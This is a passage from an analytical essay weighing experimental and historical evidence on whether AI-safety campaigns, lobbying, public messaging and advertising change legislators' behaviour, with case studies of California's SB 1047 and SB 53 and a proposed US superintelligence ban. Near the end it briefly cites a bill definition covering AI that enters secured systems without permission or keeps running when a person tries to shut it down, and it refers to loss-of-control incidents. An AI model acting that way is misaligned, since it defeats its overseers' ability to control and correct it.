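The briefings also divided the legislators. Those already inclined to support a bill were easier to convince, while the briefings did little for the rest. A campaigner who briefs a whole chamber on AI should expect the same, and may end up with firmer allies and about as many opponents as before. Group meetings might reduce this division. In another experiment in his dissertation, Zelizer found that support seemed to divide less along party lines when legislators discussed bills together.

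Zelizer repeated the briefings in 2016 to see whether their effects spread between legislators. Legislators in this state shared offices in pairs, and their assistants talked all day in a common room. He estimated that briefing one member had about 60% as much effect on their office mate as on the member. That gives some support to García Martínez's account of British politicians bringing in their colleagues. But Zelizer expects much less of this influence between colleagues on contested or prominent issues, where legislators already know more and have firmer views.

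Cosponsors don't guarantee that a bill becomes law, either. One of his bills would have stopped student officer cadets from losing part of a scholarship when their military classes used up its credit limit. The bill was good for both soldiers and students, but it failed because it would have cost roughly half a million dollars.

### The same facts from a lobbyist

Zelizer's results look encouraging for people who brief legislators, but he was working for the legislature, whereas ControlAI is an outside advocacy group. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested lobbying by outsiders in four experiments between 2016 and 2018.

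For one experiment, the researchers returned to the Southern legislature with another 16 veterans' bills. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues briefed some members in person, and a caucus staffer gave other members the same information. The campaigner was well connected, having interned at the legislature, attended caucus meetings and interviewed legislators on his own television show. He met 22 of the 24 members on his list.

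The campaigner had no detectable effect. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3% in the control group. The figure for the staffer was 26.7%, but two popular bills had by chance come up too often in the staffer's briefings, which inflated it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between bills, the staffer's effect fell to 4.0 percentage points and the campaigner's was −1.2.

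Camp and colleagues conclude that the information works when it comes from a staffer but not from a lobbyist, but their numbers support this only weakly. The standard error on the staffer's effect, a measure of how much chance could have moved it, is 3.1 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a small loss to a gain of 10 points. The 2015 experiment, in which Zelizer was the staffer, is better evidence that a staffer can persuade people. One charming or unusually well-prepared intern could account for much of the difference between insiders and outsiders.

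The evidence that the lobbyists failed is firmer. The other three experiments took place in a Northern legislature with high salaries and year-round sessions. A college's in-house lobbyist asked around 200 legislators to tweet their support for student aid and building grants, and sent each a one-page research report on one of the two, chosen at random. The report made no difference that year or when he tried again the next. The president of a trade association then emailed 96 legislators about student aid, but not 100 others, and nobody in either group tweeted.

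Given the margins of error, the report and the campaigner's briefings probably did not raise support by more than about 3 points. Tweets are an odd outcome to measure because a lot of lobbying is meant to stay private, but the college's lobbyist said that tweets would be a big win for him.

There are two reasons not to dismiss lobbying altogether. First, these bills were mostly finished, and a lobbyist may have more influence during drafting. ControlAI has helped to write bills and amendments, a kind of work the experiments didn't test. Second, the college lobbyists insisted on contacting party leaders themselves, so the researchers couldn't assign those leaders at random, and the results exclude the people whose support matters most.

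Personal contact may also matter more than the information. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Christian Grose and others in which lobbying a legislator's staffer over dinner raised public support for a budget item by 12 points. Lobbying in the capitol building had no such effect.

Money helps people get a meeting. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and local members who had donated to campaigns. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors. Those offices offered a meeting with a senior official three to four times as often as the others. The experiment did not measure what the visitors achieved in the meetings, but it suggests that an AI company with a campaign budget starts with an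 advantage over a small non-profit.

### When voters get in touch

The strongest results on actual votes come from experiments in which legislators heard from or about their own constituents. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a proposed tax rebate. They gave a random half of the state's House members the results for their own district. Those members were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. The researchers took no side, so some members became less likely to support the rebate.

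Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University studied campaigns that asked voters to contact their legislators. The organisers let him choose at random which legislators to target. In *Contacting your legislator?*, he reports that messages from constituents can have a large effect on votes. One campaign, in New Hampshire, used emails to support a bill on smoke-free workplaces. In Michigan, he and Richard Cole found that calls about an anti-bullying bill raised the chance of a supportive vote by about 12 percentage points.

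An experiment by Alan Yan, which Camp and colleagues also summarise, compared voters and lobbyists more directly. A phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some sign that calls from constituents did.

This makes sense if legislators care about re-election, because a constituent's call gives them information about how people may vote, and a lobbyist's research report doesn't. It is also a reason to be cautious about dismissing ControlAI's public emails for producing so few signatures. But the callers in Michigan wanted a yes vote on one bill, while an MP who receives an email about superintelligence usually has nothing to vote on.

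### Do officials believe experts?

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) found that American state and local policymakers moved towards expert evidence in both their beliefs and their policy preferences, whichever party it favoured. In a national survey, Lee showed them established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that the evidence suited Republicans in some and Democrats in others. The result is evidence against one explanation for the lobbyists' failure, that politicians ignore evidence they dislike.

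Changing a survey answer commits an official to nothing, so it is much easier than changing a vote. The word "established" also matters, because Lee could tell officials what experts had concluded. AI researchers agree that the risk deserves attention, but they don't agree on a pause. If a campaigner claimed that they did, a company could quickly find a professor to contradict the claim.

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They gave more weight to large studies, but no more to studies from poor countries than to studies from rich ones.

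For another experiment, the researchers invited mayors to a session at a national convention, where they presented evidence that letters reminding people to pay their taxes increase revenue and handed out a printed summary. Columbia Business School reports that 15 to 24 months after this single session, officials who had attended were 33% more likely to have the policy in place. The increase was 10 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 30% to 40%. This was an increase in working policies, whereas Schiff and Schiff's 34% was an increase in clicks from an unstated base.

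| Study | What officials received | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Emails on AI to over 7,300 US state offices | Clicks and webinar attendance | Up 28% with expert information, 34% with stories |
| Zelizer | Briefings from an insider for about 75 state legislators | Cosponsorship | Up about 5 points |
| Camp and colleagues, veterans' bills | Briefings from a campaigner (24 state legislators assigned) or a staffer (29 assigned) | Cosponsorship | Campaigner −1.2 points; staffer +4.0, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |
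| Camp and colleagues, college funding | A lobbyist's research reports to about 200 state legislators, in two separate years; a trade association president's emails to 96 | Supportive tweets | −1.4, −0.9 and 0 points |
| Butler and Nickerson | District polls for half of New Mexico's House | Votes | More votes in line with the district |
| Bergan and Cole | Calls from constituents to Michigan legislators | Votes | Up about 12 points |
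| Lee | Expert findings in a survey of US state and local policymakers | Stated beliefs and preferences | Moved towards the evidence |
| Hjort and colleagues | A talk and a printed summary for Brazilian mayors | Policy in place | Up 10 points |

### Whether limits on frontier AI fit the pattern

In the successful cases, officials faced a specific decision, such as whether to cosponsor a bill or send a letter. The decision required little of them and drew little organised opposition. The mayors had the easiest decision because they could adopt the policy themselves and it brought in money.

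These conditions are an interpretation of the pattern, because no one has randomly varied them. They also don't guarantee success. Tweeting about student aid was a specific request that took almost no effort, and legislators still didn't do it. Emails about smoke-free workplaces seem to have helped despite commercial opposition. So who is asking also matters, and a voter or a trusted insider seems to do better than a lobbyist.

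Binding limits on frontier AI, the most advanced systems, meet at most one of these conditions. The Sanders–Casar bill is specific enough, since it would pause development above a computing threshold. But a legislator who supports it has to defend slowing an industry that the president wants to speed up, and may face questions about jobs and China. No legislator can impose the limit alone, whereas a Brazilian mayor could send out letters without needing others to act. A country that passed a limit would still need other countries to join it.

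The opposition is also very well organised. Axios reports that political groups that want lighter AI regulation are spending record sums against state candidates who favour tougher rules. Even a modest bill can provoke the White House. In February 2026 it sent Utah's legislators a one-line memo opposing HB 286, a Republican member's bill that would require large AI developers to be more transparent and to protect young users. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) describes how more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states responded by writing to Trump to ask him to ease the pressure. Some politicians will evidently resist their own party's president over AI, but a bill to stop companies from training their best models would be much more demanding than HB 286.

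That makes the experiments a better guide to narrower measures that companies have less reason to fight, such as incident reporting or the war games discussed at the forum in the Capitol. An insider like Zelizer could plausibly win a few extra supporters for such a bill. Democratic state legislators already share bill text and information about industry lobbying in a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators". If colleagues influence one another as they did in Zelizer's shared offices, an argument that reaches one member of the chat may reach others, though it won't reach Republicans that way.

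None of the experiments tested a campaign that lasts for years, writes its own bills and can take advantage of a shock like the Hugging Face break-in, so a few unanswered tweets don't show that such a campaign can't work. But ControlAI could learn more about the effect of its own briefings fairly easily. It could list the legislators it hopes to meet, randomly choose half to invite first, and compare signatures and speeches in the two halves before inviting the rest. The comparison would have to include legislators who declined the first invitations, because those who accept may already be more sympathetic.

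## Whether messages move the public, and whether officials follow

In the experiments on officials, constituents did better than lobbyists. So campaigners might have more success if they persuade voters first and let them press their representatives. That plan could fail because the message doesn't persuade voters, or because officials don't change what they do even when it does.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

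AI Now and other critics worry that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five stories about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

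The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment they also raised ratings for present harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. That effect was weaker in the third experiment and could have been chance. People in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

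In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so one or two stray results are unsurprising. The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence, but a large distraction effect on individuals looks unlikely.

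People can rate themselves as worried about everything at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether such stories distract funders, regulators and other institutions. AI Now's complaint was largely about money and official attention, so the experiments answer only part of it. To test the rest, someone would have to count things like grants and hearings over several years.

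### The case for talking about jobs and children

Warnings of extinction might be a poor way to recruit people, even if they do no damage to other causes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should lead with jobs, children and relationships. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to demand responsible AI.

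They give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario like "AI 2027" feel unrealistic. They engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot but has no experience comparable to a machine takeover.

The first reason is shaky. It comes from terror management theory, and 21 laboratories found little or no effect when they tried to reproduce one of the theory's best-known findings in a project called Many Labs 4. Trippenbach and colleagues also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, mobilised the public, as they say it did. They argue that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI may become easier to believe as incidents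 like the Hugging Face break-in accumulate, although that break-in was far less destructive than the bombing of a city.

Their main evidence is a message test from October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each person saw fifteen sets of four and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

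This method only produces a ranking, so the message in last place may still persuade people, and the one in first place may not get anyone to write to their representative. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single odd one, about a chatbot therapist who made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the whole mental health theme. The researchers' own focus groups also weaken the case for jobs as a theme, because people cared a lot about their work but rarely connected it with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

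Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* proposed experiments with eight conditions each in Britain and the United States. Campaigners who cite the British results, from 3,467 adults, say that extinction scored 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and harm to relationships 38. Both tests suggest that extinction recruits few people, but they differ on which message would work better. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* also casts doubt on the job loss message, since it found that Americans were less alarmed by job losses (45%) than by other threats from AI and quantum computing.

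The most serious objection is that this approach may win support for the wrong remedies. A worker who fears for their job may want retraining, and a parent may want age checks on chatbots. A government could provide both without affecting the race to superintelligence. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), 80% of local officials said stricter data privacy would be beneficial, 76% said the same of retraining, and 72% favoured rules to make deployed systems safe, robust and fair. People who fear superintelligence mostly want limits that apply before a company trains the system.

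People who favour concrete messages answer that incident reporting, outside testing and a competent regulator help with both kinds of risk. Utah's HB 286, for example, would have dealt with both. Concrete messages could plausibly lead to transparency rules, but it's harder to see how they would lead to a ban, because anger about a companion chatbot gives a legislator no particular reason to stop a training run.

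Campaigners also risk losing the trust of parents who joined out of concern about chatbots if those parents learn that the organisers mainly cared about extinction. García Martínez gives all legislators the same message partly for this reason. Her success with the word "extinction" in Parliament suggests the right message depends on the audience.

### Did fear of losing control fall by half?

Some advocates of a new message say that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as warnings of extinction multiplied. They attribute this finding to the Seismic Foundation's survey of more than 10,000 people.

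The original material doesn't support this claim. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which announced the survey, mentions neither figure. The foundation questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. One survey can't show a two-year fall, so the claim depends on an earlier poll, which campaigners who repeat it don't identify. The comparison would be fair only if that poll asked the same question in the same countries and chose its sample in a similar way. If one poll asks whether people are concerned about losing control and another asks them to pick their main concerns from a list, the second figure will usually be lower even if nobody has changed their mind.

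The foundation's own researchers also contradict the claim. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60%, citing the foundation's survey and a British government survey from 2023. One survey covered one country and the other covered five, so comparing them can't establish a steady trend, but it shows no sign of a collapse. Even the foundation's simpler figures vary between documents. The share of parents who would worry about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI is 67% in the announcement and 69% in the paper.

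### Wide support, low priority

The better polls show Americans growing warier of AI, but the timing doesn't suggest steady persuasion. TechSpot (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from late June 2026 in which 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, half the 2021 share. But Pew had already recorded 52% in the summer of 2023. Nearly all the increase came within a year of ChatGPT's release, when the pause letter and the statement on extinction also appeared. The figure is about the same after three more years of essays, interviews and letters.

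Other measures have moved more recently. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years before. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, and that trust among people under 30 fell from 30% to 20%. People under 30 are the most likely to be looking for their first job, so worry about employment may explain the drop in their trust better than warnings about superintelligence.

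Polls suggest wide support for government action. In the AP-NORC poll, 8 in 10 Americans wanted AI kept under human control. In the Seismic Foundation survey, people who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one.

These questions are about AI alone, so they don't measure how much people care about it compared with other problems. Kestin and Soares, who ran the before-and-after poll at Harvard, cite a July 2023 survey in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But when the foundation asked people in five countries about important problems in June 2025, they put the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

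AI may well have moved up the list since then. The ranking was made a year before the Hugging Face break-in, and also before Coxon's resignation and the midterm elections. To find out, a pollster would need to include AI on the same list as prices, health care and immigration, and repeat the question every few months.

A popular policy can put little pressure on a politician if few of its supporters would change their vote over it. Imagine a district with 100,000 voters, 80,000 of whom want stricter rules on AI. If 1% of them would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who opposes the rules loses 800 votes. If 5% of the other 20,000 would change theirs, perhaps because they work in the industry, a legislator who supports the rules loses 1,000. The legislator does better by siding with the minority, even before counting any money that companies might spend. The same thing happens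 in real politics. In April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. The Senate voted 54 to 46 for a bill that would have extended the checks, six votes short of the 60 it needed.

When voters pay little attention to an issue, officials rely more on specialists, which can help campaigners who work through elites and probably helped ControlAI. But low attention also helps companies, and outsiders who can't match companies' access to ministers have more reason to want voters to pay attention.

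### Eight million dollars of advertising

The Future of Life Institute has tried to get that attention with an $8 million advertising campaign about AI. That is about three cents for each of some 270 million American adults, so most people could see very little of the campaign. An opposing political group, Leading the Future, can spend more. It reported raising $125 million in 2025 and is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

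No one appears to have published a measurement of how the institute's adverts affected public opinion. National polls can't isolate the adverts' effect, because many other events in 2026 could also have made people worry about AI. The campaign's cost and the number of times the adverts appeared don't show how people responded.

Measuring the effect is possible, however. In early 2006 the political scientist Alan Gerber and three colleagues persuaded the campaign of Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, to let them choose at random where and when it launched its television adverts. They telephoned voters every day to track support for Perry. The adverts had a strong effect on that support, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

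The effects of adverts about an unfamiliar subject might last longer than those of adverts about a well-known governor. The institute could find out by running adverts in randomly chosen cities and polling people there before the adverts, immediately afterwards and two months later. It would need to ask which problems they consider most important as well as what they think of AI. If the effect fades as fast as it did in Texas, the adverts would be most useful just before an election or a vote in Congress.

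### Congress and the AI hashtag

If a campaign gets people talking, officials might take up the subject too. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs of this on Twitter. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to sort them into three overlapping groups: innovation and the economy, ethics and social effects, and competition with other countries.

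His first model compared the number of tweets in each week. When the public was unusually active (one standard deviation above normal), members of Congress also tweeted more:

| Subject | Extra congressional tweets that week | Increase over Congress's average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

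The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The reverse link, from Congress to the public, was tiny. Schiff concludes that public attention to AI leads congressional attention, but only when people discuss AI in general or its economic side.

The percentages may be somewhat high. They are based on Congress normally sending 6.66 tweets about AI a week, but 1,477 tweets over three years is about 9.5 a week. With that baseline, the first increase would be closer to 16%.

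The results also don't establish that the link between public and congressional tweets was weaker for ethics than for innovation. More public tweets about ethics did go with more congressional tweets about ethics, but the link was too uncertain to rule out chance. The p-values imply a standard error of almost 0.2 tweets on each estimate, so the 0.20-tweet gap between them has a standard error of roughly 0.26, and the two effects could easily be the same size.

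Models of this kind can show that when one group talks more, another then does too, even after allowing for each group's own habits. They can't show that the first group caused the change. A product launch or a scandal, for example, could set off both the public and Congress, with Congress taking a little longer to react. Schiff warns against reading the results as firm evidence of cause. His second model, which uses the previous two weeks' activity and includes New York Times articles, helps separate public influence from a shared trigger, and it gives similar results. Public attention accounted for 9% to 10% of the variation in congressional attention.

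People who tweet with #AI don't represent voters as a whole. Many presumably worked in technology or sold it, which would explain why they wrote about innovation nearly four times as often as ethics. Members of Congress went from almost never mentioning ethics in their tweets about AI to mentioning it in about half of them. The hashtag's users barely changed over that time, so someone else probably prompted the change in Congress. The most likely sources are academics, campaign groups and journalists, which would favour elite engagement over mass persuasion.

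The study's data end three years before ChatGPT, when members of Congress typically posted only a handful of tweets about AI each week. The data also predate the big open letters of the 2020s, and extinction wasn't one of the three subjects. The study is useful evidence that officials can follow a technical debate outside Congress, but it's a weak basis for predicting how they would respond to a campaign about superintelligence. A tweet is also a very early step on the outcome ladder.

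### Do governments do what the public wants?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether officials follow the public on issues other than AI. The closest comparison to Schiff's study is a 2019 analysis by Pablo Barberá and colleagues of tweets from the 2013–14 Congress on a wide range of issues. They found that legislators were more likely to follow public discussion than to lead it, but that they mainly followed their own supporters. Schiff contrasts this with his own result, since the general public didn't lead Congress in the earlier study. If Barberá's team is right, a campaigner who wants to move a Republican senator needs Republican voters to start talking about the issue, and a surge of interest among everyone else may do little.

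In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed studies of whether public opinion affects policy. He found that it did in about three-quarters of the cases that researchers had tested, and that the effect was larger when the issue was more salient. The effect remained when researchers took interest groups and elites into account. Trippenbach and colleagues cite this review in their argument for mobilising the public.

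Burstein argued in 2006 that estimates of the public's influence, including his own earlier figure, were too high. Pollsters ask about issues that people care about, so researchers mostly study those, and politicians have most reason to listen to the public on those issues. For AI, the link between an issue's salience and the public's influence is therefore more relevant than the average influence across issues.

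In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached the much gloomier conclusion that the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect on US policy once the researchers accounted for those of affluent people and organised interest groups. They took 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each change happened within four years. People on middle incomes represented the average citizen, and people at the 90th percentile of income represented the affluent. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

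Critics objected that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things, so their influence is very hard to separate. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Peter Enns similarly argued that the middle class can get what it wants simply because richer people want it too. Gilens replied that the rich do much better when the disagreement is large. Both sides can be right, since middle-class voters who win only because richer people agree with them still get the policy they want, but have no power to insist on it.

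Trippenbach and colleagues report that optimism about AI is concentrated among better-off people, and the AI industry is rich and well organised. Under those conditions, Gilens and Page would expect the public to lose more often than it wins. Burstein would expect the public to do better if AI became an issue people vote on. The two predictions are largely compatible, and both suggest that getting some of the 80% who already want human control to care more would matter more than adding another ten points to that share.

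There is some direct evidence that officials' views on AI have shifted along with the public's. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in the United States in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and public concern rose over the same period. Officials may have listened to worried constituents, or they may have tried ChatGPT themselves or read the same news. Two surveys aren't enough to separate these explanations. Most of the officials didn't expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so their new opinions had little chance to affect policy directly.

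## Whether laws and agreements can be traced to the campaigns

Studies of hundreds of policies can show how often governments follow the public, but not whether a particular law would have passed without the people who campaigned for it. To investigate that, political scientists use process tracing. They list the rival explanations for an outcome, work out what evidence each would have left, and look for it. A campaign mattered in this sense if the outcome would have been different, or come much later, without it.

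### What a clue is worth

Suppose a senator quotes a campaign group when she introduces an AI bill. Before she speaks, an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the campaign influenced her, or odds of one to one. Sponsors often quote groups that had no influence on them, because quoting is an easy way to sound well informed. Suppose they quote the campaign in 60% of cases where it influenced them and 30% of cases where it didn't. The quotation is then twice as likely if the campaign influenced her, so the observer should double the odds to two to one, or a probability of about 67%.

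That still leaves a one in three chance that the campaign made no difference. A press release that repeats the quotation adds no independent evidence. A draft in the group's own wording, dated before the senator's, would be much stronger evidence, because it would hardly ever exist if the group had been irrelevant. Dates can also rule out any explanation that relies on something that happened after the decision.

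### What the nuclear archives show

Campaigners against nuclear weapons tried mass persuasion and quiet contact between experts, and historians can now read many of the records. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following May by 278 votes to 149. The Senate rejected it, and neither country froze its arsenal. But President Ronald Reagan, who had opposed the freeze, softened his language towards Moscow in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles.

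The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the movement much of the credit for that change. Some of his best evidence comes from the movement's opponents. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, had worked against the movement and had little reason to exaggerate its influence. He told Wittner that officials had seen the freeze as a serious threat to funding for new weapons, and perhaps to Reagan's re-election.

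Beth Fischer, a political scientist, puts more weight on the war scares of late 1983, when a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet leaders. Reagan also saw *The Day After* that autumn and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Other historians credit his military build-up, his long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons, or Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan first proposed eliminating intermediate-range nuclear missiles in November 1981, seven months before the New York march, so the march can't explain the proposal, though the huge protests in Western Europe that autumn might.

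The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together in private, much as the dialogues between American and Chinese AI scientists do now. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London jointly proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests. These could replace some of the inspections that Soviet leaders regarded as spying. In December, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy and offered to accept three such stations on Soviet soil. It is hard to explain how he came to offer such an unusual technical measure three months after the meeting unless the scientists' proposal influenced him.

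It is easier to explain why Khrushchev wrote at all, because both leaders badly wanted an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis in October. Their governments then failed to agree on the number of inspections, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so it needed no black boxes. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later used Soviet documents and interviews to argue that scientists' contacts also helped bring about limits on missile defences. Sceptics answer that Soviet leaders could see for themselves that those defences were expensive and worked badly.

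Even with letters and diaries to read, historians find it easier to show that an idea reached a leader than to show that the leader would have acted differently without it. Researchers who study AI policy in 2026 have almost no such material. They have news reports, along with speeches and press releases that were written to make an impression.

### California's two bills

Campaigners officially sponsored SB 1047. The sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode, a group founded by young people worried about AI. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. Developers who failed could have been taken to court. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta,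 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main stated reason was that it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and uses the same computing threshold, so the scope of SB 1047 was probably not his real objection. The two bills differ more in what they demand of companies. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for the harm a model does.

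SB 53 has a well-documented history. After the veto, Newsom asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two other experts to lead a working group on frontier AI. Wiener's new bill at first only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In June 2025 the working group published its final report, which recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. In July Wiener added both to SB 53 and cited the report. Because the changes followed the report's recommendations within weeks, this is about as good as evidence of influence gets without access to private papers.

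SB 53 can be traced to Governor Newsom's expert working group rather than directly to the campaigners. But campaign groups also sponsored SB 53, and Newsom set up the working group because he had vetoed their first bill, so that bill probably made SB 53 possible.

The companies' interests explain why SB 53 requires so little. It mainly requires developers to publish a safety plan, which the largest ones had already promised to do at the Seoul summit. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while other companies said they preferred federal rules. The July draft would also have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before the final vote. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, so the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified under that heading.

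### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the clause, a vote that Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists among the industry's setbacks. If the clause had survived, SB 53 might never have become law, or companies could have ignored it.

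Events in the days before the vote are unusually easy to trace. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against the clause, and child safety groups and Steve Bannon were campaigning against it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, who was leading the effort to keep the clause. Under the compromise, the clause would have lasted five years, with exceptions for laws that protect children and artists. Opponents said the exceptions wouldn't work, and Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day after it became public. She then introduced the amendment that removed the clause.

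Pressure from campaigners therefore very probably changed the result. But Blackburn's stated reasons were about children, musicians and how technology companies treat conservatives, and protecting country singers from voice clones has little to do with superintelligence. Groups that do worry about catastrophe, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also lobbied against the clause, but the governors and child safety groups would almost certainly have fought it even if these groups had not.

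The vote count also exaggerates how far senators agreed. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause, because he had nothing to gain from defending it once the deal had collapsed. As in Granovetter's model, one well-placed person changed her mind and most of the others followed. On a cautious reading, a bare majority opposed the clause and the rest preferred to be on the winning side.

In December 2025 Trump also pressed the states by executive order, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says the replacement removes many important safety and testing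 requirements.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Sanders–Casar bill has close ties to campaigners. ControlAI, which had written a similar bill in Britain, reportedly advised on it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) carries a photograph of Sanders addressing the Pro-Human Assembly eight days before he unveiled the bill. Named employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, spoke only for himself and called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of current development.

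Sanders probably introduced the bill on 23 September, the date in all but one of the reports. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives 3 September, which would put the bill before the assembly and Amodei's essay, but this is probably a typo. ExecutiveGov says the sponsors issued their statement on a Wednesday, which fits the 23rd but not the 3rd.

Even so, Sanders's staff can't have designed a new cabinet department in eight days, so the idea did not come from the assembly. He had discussed AI with Hinton in public in November 2025 and called for a moratorium on new data centres the next month. It seems most likely that campaigners found a senator who already distrusted the industry and helped turn that distrust into a proposal about superintelligence.

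The bill's wording also contains clues, though three sources describe its definition of superintelligence differently. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar by including AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. An AI that merely matched people would usually count as AGI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives a third version, with criteria that include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down.

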